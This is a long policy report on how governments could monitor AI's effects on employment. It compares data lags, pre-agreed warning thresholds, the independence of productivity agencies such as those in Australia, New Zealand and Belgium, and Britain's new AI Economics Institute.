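| DEWR: February data still the latest in December | 10 | 2.7 times | 6.9 times |
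| Australian business survey: June 2025 data published in June 2026 | 12 | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| New Zealand: request to government response | 28 | 16 times | 220 times |

At the seven-month doubling time that the UK government cited, the length of tasks AI can complete would double four times in New Zealand's 28 months, growing from one working week to about four months. At the current rate, it would double nearly eight times, growing from one working week to more than four years.

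These figures apply mainly to software tasks and do not forecast AI's effect on jobs. The 3.6-month rate may not last, and Naam's data suggest that performance on ordinary work is improving more slowly. Still, the figures show that a government that takes more than two years to respond may be acting on an outdated description of AI.

Suppose Australian firms stop hiring graduates for some jobs in January 2027. If the bureau and DEWR kept to their 2026 timetable, the change would appear in the February data and in a July report. If the government then took as long to respond as New Zealand's did, its response would come in October 2028, 21 months after the hiring stopped. Publishing the data instantly would save only six of those months.

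That example assumes that the change is obvious at once. At the pace DEWR estimated, its model would need about 11 quarters, or nearly three years, to reliably detect that employment in exposed occupations had fallen behind its earlier trend. If the loss were five times as fast, detection would take about three quarters. Employment data can therefore give a reasonably prompt warning of rapid displacement, but not of slow displacement.

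### Annual reports and quick bulletins

Most of Europe's National Productivity Boards report once a year. The average age of the latest figures is their age at publication plus half the time between reports. If a yearly report uses data that are six months old, ministers will rely on figures that are a year old on average. A quarterly bulletin with data one month old would cut that to two and a half months.

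An agency could publish fast indicators first and add employment figures later. METR can usually publish a new time horizon within weeks of testing a system. Britain's business survey takes only days to report how many firms use AI, while detailed employment figures take months. Ireland's council could combine these kinds of data in the short bulletins it already issues.

A quarterly bulletin gives the agency less time to consult outside experts or wait for revised data, and a quarterly change is more likely than an annual one to be noise. An annual report is therefore a better place to judge whether AI caused a change, and the two work well together if the bulletin only describes what has changed.

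### Thresholds agreed in advance

Since most of the delay in the Australian example came after the report, governments could save the most time by deciding beforehand how they would react. For example, the finance and labour ministers might agree that if hiring of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 10% more than in other occupations, the government would open a retraining scheme it had already designed and budgeted. The government could then act without first spending a year debating whether the fall was large enough to matter.

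This requires planning for bad outcomes. In the same Lords debate, Lord Pitkeathley asked the government to test how well its plans would cope if AI displaced workers much faster than new jobs appeared. Lord Leong replied by describing the government's plans to train 10 million people in AI skills, but did not commit to the test. A ministry that ran such a test would at least learn which schemes it could not expand quickly.

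The main objection to thresholds is that they cause false alarms. The UK assessment describes a study by Klein Teeselink, who found that British job postings fell more in occupations with higher exposure to AI. The effect became statistically significant about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but by about 20 months after the release, postings were back to their original level. If the government had started work on a response in month seven and taken 15 months, as New Zealand's did, its scheme would have opened after postings had recovered.

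Chance alone can also cause false alarms. If an agency checks 20 groups of occupations every quarter, and each has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant fall when nothing has happened, the agency would raise one false alarm a quarter on average. It could wait for confirmation, but that would delay real warnings. The table assumes that each check detects a real fall 60% of the time and that errors are independent.

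| When the agency issues a warning | False alarms | Average wait after a real fall begins |
|---|---|---|
| After one significant fall | One a quarter | 5 months |
| After falls in two quarters in a row | One every 5 years | 13 months |
| After falls in three quarters in a row | One every 100 years | 27 months |
| After falls in two sources in the same quarter | One every 5 years | 8 months |

Waiting for a signal to appear in three consecutive quarters almost eliminates false alarms, but the warning then takes more than two years. Comparing two sources in the same quarter protects against false alarms as well as waiting for a second quarter does, and gives the warning five months sooner. The sources must be independent, such as payroll records and job advertisements.

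A government can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Suppose missing a wave of displacement would cost a country A$100 million. An extra employer survey costing A$1 million would be worthwhile if the chance of displacement were above 1%, while a A$50 million retraining programme would need a chance above 50%. After a single significant fall, the agency could publish the figures and question employers. If a second source confirmed the fall, the Australian Treasurer could ask the Productivity Commission to hold an inquiry with hearings, in which it can demand evidence from firms. The government would need to spend heavily only after that.

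Forecasts can also underestimate progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered this forecast much too conservative, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the November figure of about a working week is close to the top of the range Cotra gave in January. A government that waits for proof to avoid overreacting can therefore respond too late if progress is rapid.

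Passing a capability threshold should therefore prompt the agency to examine an occupation more closely, but should not trigger spending. The agency would also need to keep the threshold up to date. If a government had decided in January 2026 to act when METR's time horizon passed 20 hours, the rule would have been unusable from May, when METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, until the November update. Ministers would need to name a substitute indicator from the start, just as DEWR needs a way to keep monitoring when the statistics bureau changes its occupation codes.

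## Could an agency publish findings its government did not want?

Most national productivity agencies could publish an unwelcome finding about AI and jobs, because few ministers can legally stop a report once the work is done. Ministers have more control earlier, when they appoint the members and, in some countries, choose the questions. They can also close the agency, as New Zealand's government did in 2024.

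### Who appoints the members

Belgium protects its board members best. They serve renewable four-year terms, and the law bars the government from dismissing them early. Ministers, members of parliament and people who work for a political party cannot join the board. The board writes its own internal rules, and according to the OECD, the government does not supervise its agenda or its results.

| Country | Who chooses the members | Term |
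|---|---|---|
| Belgium | The central bank, the planning bureau and an economic council choose the federal half | 4 years |
| Germany | The president, on the government's recommendation | 5 years |
| Denmark | The economy minister | 3 years |
| France | The prime minister | 2 years |
| Australia | The government | 5 years in recent appointments |

Short renewable terms let a government influence an agency without dismissing anyone. If the French board reported that AI was displacing bank clerks, the prime minister could wait for the members' two-year terms to end and appoint other economists.

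In Slovakia the economy minister chairs the productivity council, and Hungary's council also has a political head. The person responsible for the government's economic record therefore leads the body that assesses it. The OECD accepts that having a politician as chair may show real interest in the work, but only with strong safeguards for the analysis. Slovakia moved towards ministerial control when the minister replaced the head of a government analysis unit as chair. It also has no legal criteria for choosing council members. Slovenia instead turned a ministerial body into an independent one.

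In Australia, both main parties have faced complaints about partisan appointments to the Productivity Commission. MacroBusiness' *Productivity Commission goes down the toilet* (2022) criticised the 2018 choice of Michael Brennan, a former Liberal Party staffer, as chair. The Centre for Independent Studies' *Labor shows hypocrisy in partisan political appointments* describes a similar controversy when Labor named Chris Barrett, a former chief of staff. When the Treasurer appointed Danielle Wood instead, opposition senator Matt O'Sullivan warned in *Productivity Commission appointment raises GST red flags* that this might be the Commission's "death knell".

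That prediction looks wrong so far. Under Wood, the Commission has advised against a legal right to work from home and against AI rules that the Labor government had proposed. Commissioners also serve five-year terms, so they can outlast the government that chose them. Alex Robson, whom the previous government appointed as deputy chair, was still writing articles with Wood in 2024, two years after that government lost office.

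### Who chooses the questions

A minister who fears an inquiry's findings can decline to commission it. In *Purity, pragmatism, and plenty of grey*, a speech about how the Commission works, Wood (2026) explained that the Commission discusses possible inquiries with officials and politicians, but the Treasurer and the relevant minister decide the terms of reference. She recalled a cabinet minister who reportedly rejected an inquiry into his sector because he "liked a quiet life".

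The Commission can choose its own research topics, but it avoids the most contentious ones. Critics have complained that it neglects industrial relations and the cost of the climate transition. Wood replied that only a "crazy brave and probably short-lived" Commission would use its research powers on the most charged issues. She added that studying reforms politicians were almost certain to reject would waste limited resources.

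This approach is sensible for an advisory body but could fail badly for a monitor. AI's effect on jobs is a fairly safe topic while the measured effects are small, but it would become politically charged if layoffs rose quickly, which is when ministers would most need an independent account. When choosing research topics, Wood also considers whether the Commission can add to other groups' work. DEWR, Jobs and Skills Australia and the Reserve Bank already study AI and jobs, which gives the Commission another reason to avoid the subject.

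A standing duty to publish the same indicators every quarter would largely solve the problem, because nobody would have to decide during a crisis whether to investigate. Belgium's board could already choose to publish indicators this way, since its own three-member bureau selects its themes, but it lacks the staff.

### Publishing the report and getting a reply

Wood says the Commission publishes all its reports, and submissions to its inquiries are public with a few exceptions, such as those containing commercial secrets. The Treasurer cannot keep an inquiry report secret but can hold it for up to 25 sitting days, which may take months because parliament sits for only part of the year. That delay would be acceptable for an annual inquiry but too long for a quarterly warning. The Commission would do better to issue warnings through its own research, which does not need to go through the Treasurer.

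Publication does not oblige a government to act. The Australian Government Directory's *Productivity Commission (Board)* states that the Commission's influence depends on "the power of its arguments" and its public processes. Ireland's government replied in detail to each of the 20 recommendations in its council's 2020 report. The French government does not have to answer its board, but it adopted some of the board's advice, including simpler procedures for struggling businesses during the pandemic. Some countries could go further by requiring ministers to follow advice or explain why not, but even a compulsory reply can be slow or empty.

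### How New Zealand closed its commission

ACT, a small party that favours free markets and less regulation, played a part in both creating and closing New Zealand's Productivity Commission. The party made setting up a commission one of its conditions for supporting the National Party's government. The Commission opened in 2011 and survived its first change of government, when Labour took office in 2017.

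In 2020 Labour's finance minister, Grant Robertson, appointed the economist Ganesh Nana to chair the Commission. Nana came from BERL, a consultancy that had costed Labour's policies in 2017. According to the NZ Herald, Robertson also widened the Commission's mandate to include social issues and wellbeing. ACT's leader, David Seymour, criticised the appointment, and staff left in several waves.

National and ACT returned to power in late 2023, and their coalition agreement included abolishing the Commission. The next day, Nana emailed the head of the public service to say that the board had been "totally blindsided". The Public Service Commission's *OIA 2024 0027 Information request regarding Productivity Commission Chairman Ganesh Nana* (2024) reproduces the email.

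Parliament then passed the bill quickly, holding the first two readings on 30 January 2024 and the third on 1 February, according to The Hugo Group's *New Zealand Productivity Commission Act Repeal Bill*. The government used urgency, a procedure that let it skip the usual committee hearings. The New Zealand Treasury's *New Zealand Productivity Commission Act Repeal Bill* (2024), an official disclosure statement, records that no published review informed the decision, that the government consulted nobody outside the public sector, and that no analysis of costs and benefits was available. The Commission closed on 29 February, and more than 20 people lost their jobs.

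#### The government's reasons and its critics

The government said it was closing the Commission to put its budget of about NZ$6 million a year towards a new Ministry for Regulation. Seymour, who became the minister in charge, insisted that the closure was no judgement on the Commission's work. RNZ's *Legislative year begins with ending Productivity Commission* (2024) describes a parliamentary debate in which he praised its reports on housing and other subjects. He argued that governments had failed to carry out its advice, so it was better to implement the existing reports.

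Others thought the appointments mattered more. Michael Reddell, a former central bank economist who writes the blog Croaking Cassandra, supported the closure and suspected that Nana's politics were relevant. He thought the Commission's output had become less valuable even before Nana arrived, and that a small country would do better to strengthen its Treasury. He also argued that Labour ministers had managed the Commission by choosing sympathetic commissioners and giving them topics unlikely to cause trouble.

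*Grant Robertson is to blame for the end of the Productivity Commission* (Crampton, 2023) builds on an argument by Dave Heatley, a former Commission economist. Heatley thought ministers had followed an unwritten rule that commissioners should be able to work with either side of politics, and that Robertson broke it. Crampton reported that some departing staff felt mainstream economists were no longer welcome.

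The charge of partisanship also applies to the other side. A reader of Heatley's article on the New Zealand Association of Economists' blog pointed out that Graham Scott, an early commissioner, had stood for parliament for ACT in 2005. The left had distrusted the Commission from the start, so Labour may have thought it was correcting a bias.

Opposition MPs did not understand why the government wanted to close the Commission when everyone praised its work. James Shaw of the Green Party proposed keeping it, having an independent committee nominate commissioners, and legally requiring the government to respond to each recommendation. *W(h)ither New Zealand's Productivity?* (Nana, 2024) defended the Commission's long-term advice as independent of any sector or agency.

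None of this shows that the government closed the Commission to suppress a particular finding. But Reddell pointed out that the new government could not remove the commissioners, so abolishing the Commission was the only quick way to get rid of them. Strong protection against dismissal can therefore make closure more likely if a government sees the members as opponents. Heatley suggested that all commissioners could offer to resign when the government changes, or that opposition parties could have a veto over appointments. The veto looks better for a monitor, because mass resignations after an election could interrupt its work.

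#### Where the work went

Treasury took over the Commission's information, website and past research, but the New Zealand Parliament's *New Zealand Productivity Commission Act Repeal Act 2024* (2024) does not require it to finish any report that the Commission had under way. The Commission's funding went to the Ministry for Regulation, which soon had more staff than the Commission had. The Ministry reviews new and existing rules to reduce unnecessary regulation, so it did not take on the Commission's work on technology and jobs.

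That work would have been useful for monitoring AI. The New Zealand Productivity Commission's farewell article, *Neoliberal stalking horse scratched from the races*, describes how its economists and a research institute used linked official records to follow people who had lost their jobs. Half found new work immediately, and about two-thirds had done so after almost six months. The rest retired, emigrated, stopped looking or stayed unemployed for a long time. Average earnings took almost three years to recover.

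If AI displaced 3,000 office workers and the same pattern held, about 1,000 would still have no job in the country after six months. An agency with this research could tell ministers how much retraining or income support to prepare. New Zealand still has the records, but it closed the agency that used them for this research.

Other independent advisers there face similar risks. In 2026 ACT revived its policy of abolishing the Climate Change Commission, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACT policy to disestablish Climate Change Commission revived*.

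### A bias towards adoption

Even without political pressure, an agency might underreport harm because its job is to raise productivity, and firms that adopt AI usually hope to do the same. Staff may therefore treat slow adoption as the main problem and warnings as obstacles. The risk may be greater at the Australian Commission, which descends from a body whose job was to resist industries that wanted protection. Economists used to arguing against tariffs may see a union that asks for limits on AI as another group defending its members at everyone else's expense.

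In August 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission published an interim report advising the government to pause work on its proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI, which included requirements for testing, risk management and transparency. In its final report that December, the Commission called AI-specific regulation a last resort, to be used only where neither existing laws nor new rules covering every technology could deal with a harm.

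The Productivity Commission objected that the guardrails did not account for what existing laws covered and regulated companies' procedures instead of the harm itself. It also objected that they might have treated every general-purpose system above some unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, including ordinary chatbots. The Commission wanted each regulator to look for gaps in current law first, as the medicines regulator had already done.

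#### The objections

Unions reacted angrily to the Commission's report. In *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries* (2025), the national union federation, the ACTU, accused the Commission of accepting the arguments of multinational technology companies and complained that the report had no plan for sharing the gains or involving workers in decisions about AI. In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), the media workers' union, MEAA, questioned the Commission's basic assumption, arguing that higher productivity no longer reliably raises wages.

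Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, agreed in *Submission to the Productivity Commission* that regulation should usually apply to all technologies. But they thought the Commission's interim report was forceful about AI's possible benefits, even speculative ones, and sceptical about harms that Australians were already experiencing. The report valued the benefits at A$116 billion and gave no estimate for the harms.

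To show that such estimates were possible, they suggested that AI might be adding about A$500 million a year to losses from scams. The figure is rough because they attributed to AI a rise of more than 25% in losses in the first four months of 2025 and assumed the rise would last all year. Reported losses had fallen in 2024. Even if the figure is right, it is less than half a percent of A$116 billion. Their other main example was Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. The government expected it to save A$1.7 billion but paid A$2.4 billion to the people affected. Robodebt did not use AI, as they acknowledged, but it shows that a badly governed system can cost more than it was expected to save.

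The Gradient Institute (2025), which researches AI safety, objected that the Commission was applying ordinary regulatory principles to an exceptional technology whose future abilities were uncertain. Business groups generally supported the Commission. In Accounting Times, the head of the Business Council called the Commission's advice a "sensible middle ground".

#### The Commission's reply

The Human Technology Institute had proposed a quick search for the worst legal gaps alongside work on a flexible new law for high-risk AI. The Commission replied that the government would then design the law without knowing which gaps it had to fill. It also argued that untested economy-wide rules would create uncertainty and discourage investment. It accepted that some harms might eventually need AI-specific laws, and called for the reviews of existing law to begin immediately.

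The Commission did respond to criticism on other subjects. Its interim report had asked for views on letting AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission, which the unions called theft. The final report recommended no change to copyright law for three years. The Commission also replaced an interim proposal on privacy that the institute had called untested. The public draft gave critics a chance to change the Commission's advice, which most of Europe's boards do not offer the general public.

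The final report still did not put a cost on AI's harms. Its modelling covers the gains from AI, from better use of data and from lighter privacy rules. The Commission cited studies of Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, to show that regulation can be expensive, including one that found the law had halved the number of new apps entering the market. The institute's complaint applies to these studies too, because they do not count the privacy violations the law may have prevented.

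The Treasurer's terms of reference do not fully explain this imbalance. The Treasurer asked for measurable benefits, but also, where possible, for effects on different groups of households. The Commission could have estimated what displaced workers might lose, or at least shown how its A$116 billion estimate would change if total hours fell.

The dispute is better evidence that the Commission is biased in what it chooses to measure than that it is reluctant to publish. Its advice went against the government's own proposal, although by December the government had also decided to rely mainly on existing laws. A simple rule could reduce this bias in a monitor by requiring the agency, whenever it publishes an estimate of AI's gains, to publish an estimate of the jobs, hours and pay at risk with the same range of uncertainty.

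An agency's leaders matter as well as its mandate. In its farewell article, the New Zealand Commission recalled that critics had first called it a "neoliberal stalking horse" and later accused it of caring too much about people's feelings.

### Pressure on the statistics

Even a completely independent agency can depend on figures from people who are not independent. On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed that the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

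Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticised the bureau, and withdrew the nomination within two months. In January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau's own staff.

The bureau has continued to publish unwelcome revisions, such as the 2026 cut to its estimate of productivity growth in late 2025. That is reassuring, but AI could put the bureau under much more pressure. If AI began to displace workers quickly, the first official sign might be a poor jobs report followed by large downward revisions, which is what led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Even if nobody changed a number, employers who thought the figures were political might stop answering the surveys.

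A lack of money can also damage the data unintentionally. In 2024 the bureau planned to save money by dropping about 5,000 of the 60,000 households in its monthly survey, until Congress provided extra funds. The cut would have made sampling errors about 4% larger, a small change for the national unemployment rate but a bigger problem for occupations that already have few people in the sample. In 2025 the bureau stopped collecting prices in a few cities because it lacked resources. Statisticians use prices to work out how much of a rise in sales is real output, so poorer price data make productivity figures less reliable.

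A budget dispute did more harm than either of these savings. The government shutdown in October and November 2025 stopped the bureau from conducting its October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. An agency using the survey to track young workers in jobs exposed to AI would have a permanent gap in its series.

A different weakness of data from AI companies is that the companies can stop sharing them at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which products their published statistics cover and how to classify the work, and neither is obliged to continue a series that begins to show customers replacing staff. The companies may also have conflicting interests, such as wanting investors to see heavy use and politicians to see few lost jobs. Anthropic's chief executive has also publicly warned of very large job losses.

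Australia's Productivity Commission could try to demand the records during an inquiry with hearings, but it might struggle to enforce the demand against a company based abroad. It would be safer to use company data as a supplement and to avoid basing any main indicator on a single supplier.

### What closeness to ministers buys

An agency's independence is of limited use if the government ignores its findings. The OECD found that bodies at a distance from ministers can concentrate on long-term problems and are less exposed to vested interests, while those closer to government have more opportunity to shape policy. The US Council of Economic Advisers, for instance, regularly helps analyse federal regulations before they take effect. In Chile, all major bills are assessed for their effect on productivity.

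New Zealand's experience supports this argument. The Commission was legally independent, and both Seymour and the Commission, in its farewell article, said that governments had not acted on much of its advice. Ireland's council is closer to officials, and the OECD says those links helped the council write recommendations that ministers could readily answer.

But these are only examples, and the OECD does not show that ministers in Slovakia or Portugal act on their boards' findings more often than ministers in Belgium do. Closeness to government also does not guarantee better data, since Australia's Commission has wide access from outside government. A monitor close to government would mainly gain a minister's attention.

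An agency could get some of the government's attention without giving up control of its findings. France's Council of Economic Analysis, a separate advisory body, is formally chaired by the prime minister, but an independent economist leads its work and its members choose their own subjects. A body monitoring AI and jobs could copy that arrangement and announce its publication dates a year ahead. Ministers would have time to prepare a response but could not delay a bad result until after an election.

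## Should governments extend productivity agencies or build new monitors?

A government that already has a well-staffed productivity agency would probably do better to extend it than to build a new monitor. A government without one has more reason to create a specialist institute, as Britain did in 2026. Either kind of body would need stronger rights to collect data and publish results than most governments have granted.

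### Britain's new institute

The British government started small when the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced the AI and the Future of Work Unit on 28 January 2026. The Unit worked on the six families of indicators described earlier. Markson (2026) reported in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* that it would research AI's effects on the economy and advise ministers on when they needed new policies. Its expert panel included Mike Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect.

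The Unit was a separate body for a little over four months. In March Rachel Reeves, then finance minister, announced plans for a larger institute to monitor AI's impact on productivity and jobs, according to AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. The AI Economics Institute opened on 8 June and absorbed the Unit, including its work programme and union contacts.

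The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the technology department. Its chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. A director and a chief economist run its daily work.

The Institute's role is to gather and analyse evidence on how AI is affecting the British economy, and to build models and scenarios of what it might do next. In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) promises regular indicators, dashboards for government departments and studies of how adopting AI affects firms and workers. If it delivers these, it will cover description and attribution, and the scenarios could help ministers prepare for a warning.

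The Institute also wants its scenarios to vary how the economy adjusts, not only how fast firms adopt AI. In the translation example, that means modelling both weak and strong client responses to lower prices. Scenarios that varied only the speed of adoption would change when the bureau reached a given number of jobs, but not the number itself.

#### Its data and its limits

More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. The Institute also took over the Unit's access to LinkedIn data. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising to share insights about AI use in Britain.

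These agreements are useful but weak. In the joint statement, the four AI developers do not promise any particular records, and part of what they offer builds on analysis they already publish. The 20 companies volunteered, and a company planning to halve its graduate intake has little reason to volunteer.

The Institute did not start with guaranteed access to official records either. The UK government said it would work with the tax authority and the statistics office to explore what they could make available. Belgium's productivity board has a stronger legal claim to government data than the Institute had then.

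The Institute does not make policy, and the government's priorities shape its research agenda. It will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate. Australia's Productivity Commission, by contrast, publishes all its reports. Under the British arrangement, a dashboard showing a collapse in graduate hiring could circulate among departments for months without the public seeing it.

#### Six weeks later

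On 22 July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised the government. Other departments would take over the work of the technology department, one of the Institute's two owners (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). By September the prime minister's office and the Treasury were to share the Institute (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026). Some of the old department's staff still did not know where they would work.

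The change may help the Institute, since few bodies are closer to power than the prime minister's office. But it happened within weeks of the launch and without an act of parliament. New Zealand's government needed an act to close its Productivity Commission, although parliament passed it in only three days.

The Institute kept its political support. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year for studying how AI will reshape jobs and industry, roughly half of what Australia spends on its Productivity Commission. The same package gave the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million.

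In late November the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked what the government was doing to monitor AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. The minister Andrew Western's reply, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), cited an extra £23 million for the Institute and several training schemes. It included no figures on graduate or entry-level hiring and no findings from the Institute, which was almost six months old. That is a short time for original research, but a simple table of published statistics would have answered part of the question.

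#### Why the government wanted its own analysts

The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan had earlier put the potential gain from AI at £400 billion by 2030. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that this figure came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First.

The government's central estimate is now £120 billion, within a range of £55 billion to £140 billion. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the Google report estimated the "value" that generative AI tools could create and the government estimated additional output in 2030. Still, a minister who planned tax revenue around the larger figure could have been badly wrong, and it took government analysts to produce the smaller one.

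Specialist bodies can also run experiments that an ordinary economics agency would struggle to design. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* (2026) describes a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on workplace tasks, using a representative sample of British workers. Such studies fill a gap between capability tests and employment figures. METR's tests measure whether an AI system can finish a task alone, while these studies can measure how much faster a typical worker finishes it with AI.

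### Australia's division of labour

Australia has the world's best-known productivity commission but gave most of the monitoring to other bodies. The employment department, DEWR, tracks employment in occupations exposed to AI and says it will continue. Jobs and Skills Australia supplies the exposure scores, and the Reserve Bank has its own tool. The Treasury covers the outlook. *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* (Grattan, 2026) describes a Treasury paper that found limited effects on the labour market so far and forecast that they would accelerate unevenly across industries.

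The split probably reflects where the expertise already was, since Jobs and Skills Australia also maintains the vacancy index that DEWR uses. The Productivity Commission was busy with its inquiry into data and digital technology. Asking DEWR was therefore the quickest way to get a first set of figures.

The arrangement has advantages. DEWR's economists sit in the ministry that would run many of the programmes for displaced workers. The Reserve Bank is independent of the government and talks regularly with businesses. If one body stopped its work after an election or a budget cut, others would carry on.

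But nobody is responsible for the overall assessment. DEWR's framework has no forecasts, while the Treasury expects effects to grow. The Productivity Commission assumed no net loss of work when it estimated the gains. To work out how much output Australia would gain if the Treasury were right about jobs, a minister would have to combine three sets of assumptions. The monitors also provide little check on one another, since DEWR and the Reserve Bank use the same exposure scores.

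DEWR also has no legal duty to publish the next update. A department can drop a series more quietly than a government can close a commission, as when New Zealand's ministry let its general labour market dashboard lapse with a notice on a web page.

### American plans and proposals

The United States has the data sources for good monitoring, including a large statistical system and private payroll data, but has not put one body in charge of monitoring. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to produce recurring analyses of AI's effects on workers and plan for different scenarios. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is in the same department, so the hub would start close to the data.

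In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter. Each employer would report how many people it had laid off because of AI, how many it had hired or retrained, and how many posts it had decided not to fill.

Official statistics lack that last number. But each employer would decide what counted as "because of AI". A company that had hired too many people might blame AI, because that sounds better to investors than bad planning. A company that was replacing staff with AI might call the cuts a reorganisation. The reports would be most useful if the department could check them against payroll records, for example to see whether firms reporting unfilled graduate posts had hired fewer graduates.

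According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh appointed five task forces to examine how the central bank operates, including one on productivity and jobs. The economist Charles Jones leads that task force with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. Andreessen and Sharma know the technology well, but they work for companies that stand to profit from the spread of AI, so workers may also want an assessment from people without that financial interest.

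Outside government, the Yale Budget Lab keeps updating its analysis, and its October edition again found no clear sign that AI has affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). An independent group like this can publish whatever it finds, but it cannot compel anyone to give it data, and it lasts only as long as its funders are interested.

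### Extending a productivity agency

The best argument for extending an existing agency is that it already has a legal basis, a public record and a habit of publishing, and ministers cannot easily stop its reports. An agency that studies the whole economy can also report output, hours and jobs together, which Australia's monitors have not done. Only the Australian Commission can make a firm explain its hiring, through inquiries with hearings.

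Few agencies have that much to build on. A wider mandate would mean little for a board whose members meet a few times a year and rely on a ministry for their secretariat. Even the larger agencies lack people who understand AI systems, and the Australian Productivity Commission's recent work shows how easily a productivity agency can measure gains and leave others to measure losses.

Widening a mandate is also risky, as the dispute over New Zealand's commission suggests. An agency that shifted its focus from tariffs and housing to layoffs might lose its old supporters before it won support from unions. Adding a narrow duty to publish certain indicators on AI and work would be safer than rewriting the agency's purpose.

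In the EU, the Council could add employment to the topics in its 2016 Recommendation. The Recommendation would still not be binding, but no one could then tell a board that wanted to study job displacement that the subject was outside its mandate.

### Building a specialist institute

A new institute can hire engineers who test AI systems to work with economists who analyse payroll data, a combination no productivity agency seems to have tried. Technology companies may also find it easier to deal with one office that understands their products. Britain's government modelled the AI Economics Institute on the AI Security Institute, hoping to attract similar talent.

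It is also the only realistic way to start quickly in a country without an official productivity agency. Britain's Productivity Commission belongs to two research institutes, so ministers could not have given it a statutory duty without first turning it into a different kind of body.

The drawbacks of extending an existing agency concern independence and continuity. The British institute works for the same government that wants 10 million workers to learn AI skills and sees AI as a source of growth. Its chair, Simon Johnson, does not seem inclined to play down the risks, however. In an interview, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem* (Wong, 2026), he said AI would probably replace many people in routine work, including white-collar workers at the start of their careers, though it was too early to be sure.

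A chair with his own reputation offers some protection, because he could resign publicly if ministers suppressed a result. But that protection ends when he leaves, and a later government could appoint someone more cautious without changing any rules.

### Using ministries and the central bank

Ministries can start monitoring immediately, since a framework like DEWR's needs only data that most governments already have. The people who produce the figures can also easily talk to the people who design retraining schemes. For a small country, or one that doubts AI will matter much, monitoring by a ministry may be enough for now.

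A ministry's economists answer to a minister, though, and a minister facing an election may not want a quarterly count of lost jobs. Central banks are much more independent and already publish bad news about the economy, but their interest is narrower. A bank that studies how AI affects inflation may not be able to tell a minister which towns need help.

Central banks also guard their independence by staying out of arguments over policy. A central bank that regularly reported on automation might be pressed to say whether the government should tax it.

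### Pooling Europe's boards

Small European boards could share the work. Thomas and Reinstaller propose a European Productivity Board, either an independent agency or a body linked to the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission on budgets. It would have a permanent secretariat, financial autonomy and unrestricted rights to publish. Its members would be experts serving in a personal capacity for fixed terms of four or five years. The board would advise the Commission, report to the European Parliament, and harmonise the data and methods of the national boards.

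The proposal concerns productivity and competitiveness in general, and monitoring AI's effect on jobs is not part of it. But pooling would help with the problem of small samples. In the earlier example, a labour survey that reached 25 translators could detect only a fall of more than half. Ten countries of that size would together have about 250 in their samples. Using the same formula:

smallest detectable fall ≈ 2 × √2 ÷ √250 ≈ 18%

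That is a large improvement, and it requires no extra interviews. But it depends on every country using the same occupation codes, and it would only detect a fall that most of the ten countries shared. If translators lost work in Finland and gained it in Portugal, the pooled figure could show no change.

One team with AI expertise could also serve boards that will never be able to afford one. No single government could close the European board over a report it disliked.

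The main drawback of a European body is that it does not exist, and EU members have resisted a similar idea before. In 2016 the Council removed the Commission's coordinating role from the original plan for national boards. A European body would also need permission from each national statistics office to use confidential records, which could take years. Unemployment benefits and retraining are mostly national responsibilities, so a report to the European Parliament would go to people who control few of the relevant programmes.

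Harmonising methods would be a sensible first step and would not need a new institution. The national boards already meet as a network, and they could agree on one set of exposure scores and one definition of a new hire.

### How the options compare

| | Widened productivity agency | Specialist institute | Ministries and central bank | European Productivity Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to microdata | Good in Australia, Denmark and the Netherlands, poor for many boards | Depends on agreements with tax and statistics offices | Good, but spread over several bodies | Needs permission country by country |
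| AI expertise | Little at present | Strongest | Little; relies on outside exposure scores | One team could serve many countries |
| Speed | Slow if annual, quick if it adds a bulletin | Months to set up, longer to produce results | Fastest to start | Years to set up |
| Independence | Usually strong over publication, weaker over appointments | Weak if it sits inside government | Weak in ministries, strong in central banks | Strong on paper |
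| Public trust | Good record of open reports, but unions may suspect a bias towards adoption | Untested | Varies with trust in the government | Little known to the public |
| Cost | Low where staff exist | About £10 million a year in Britain | Lowest | Unknown, but shared |

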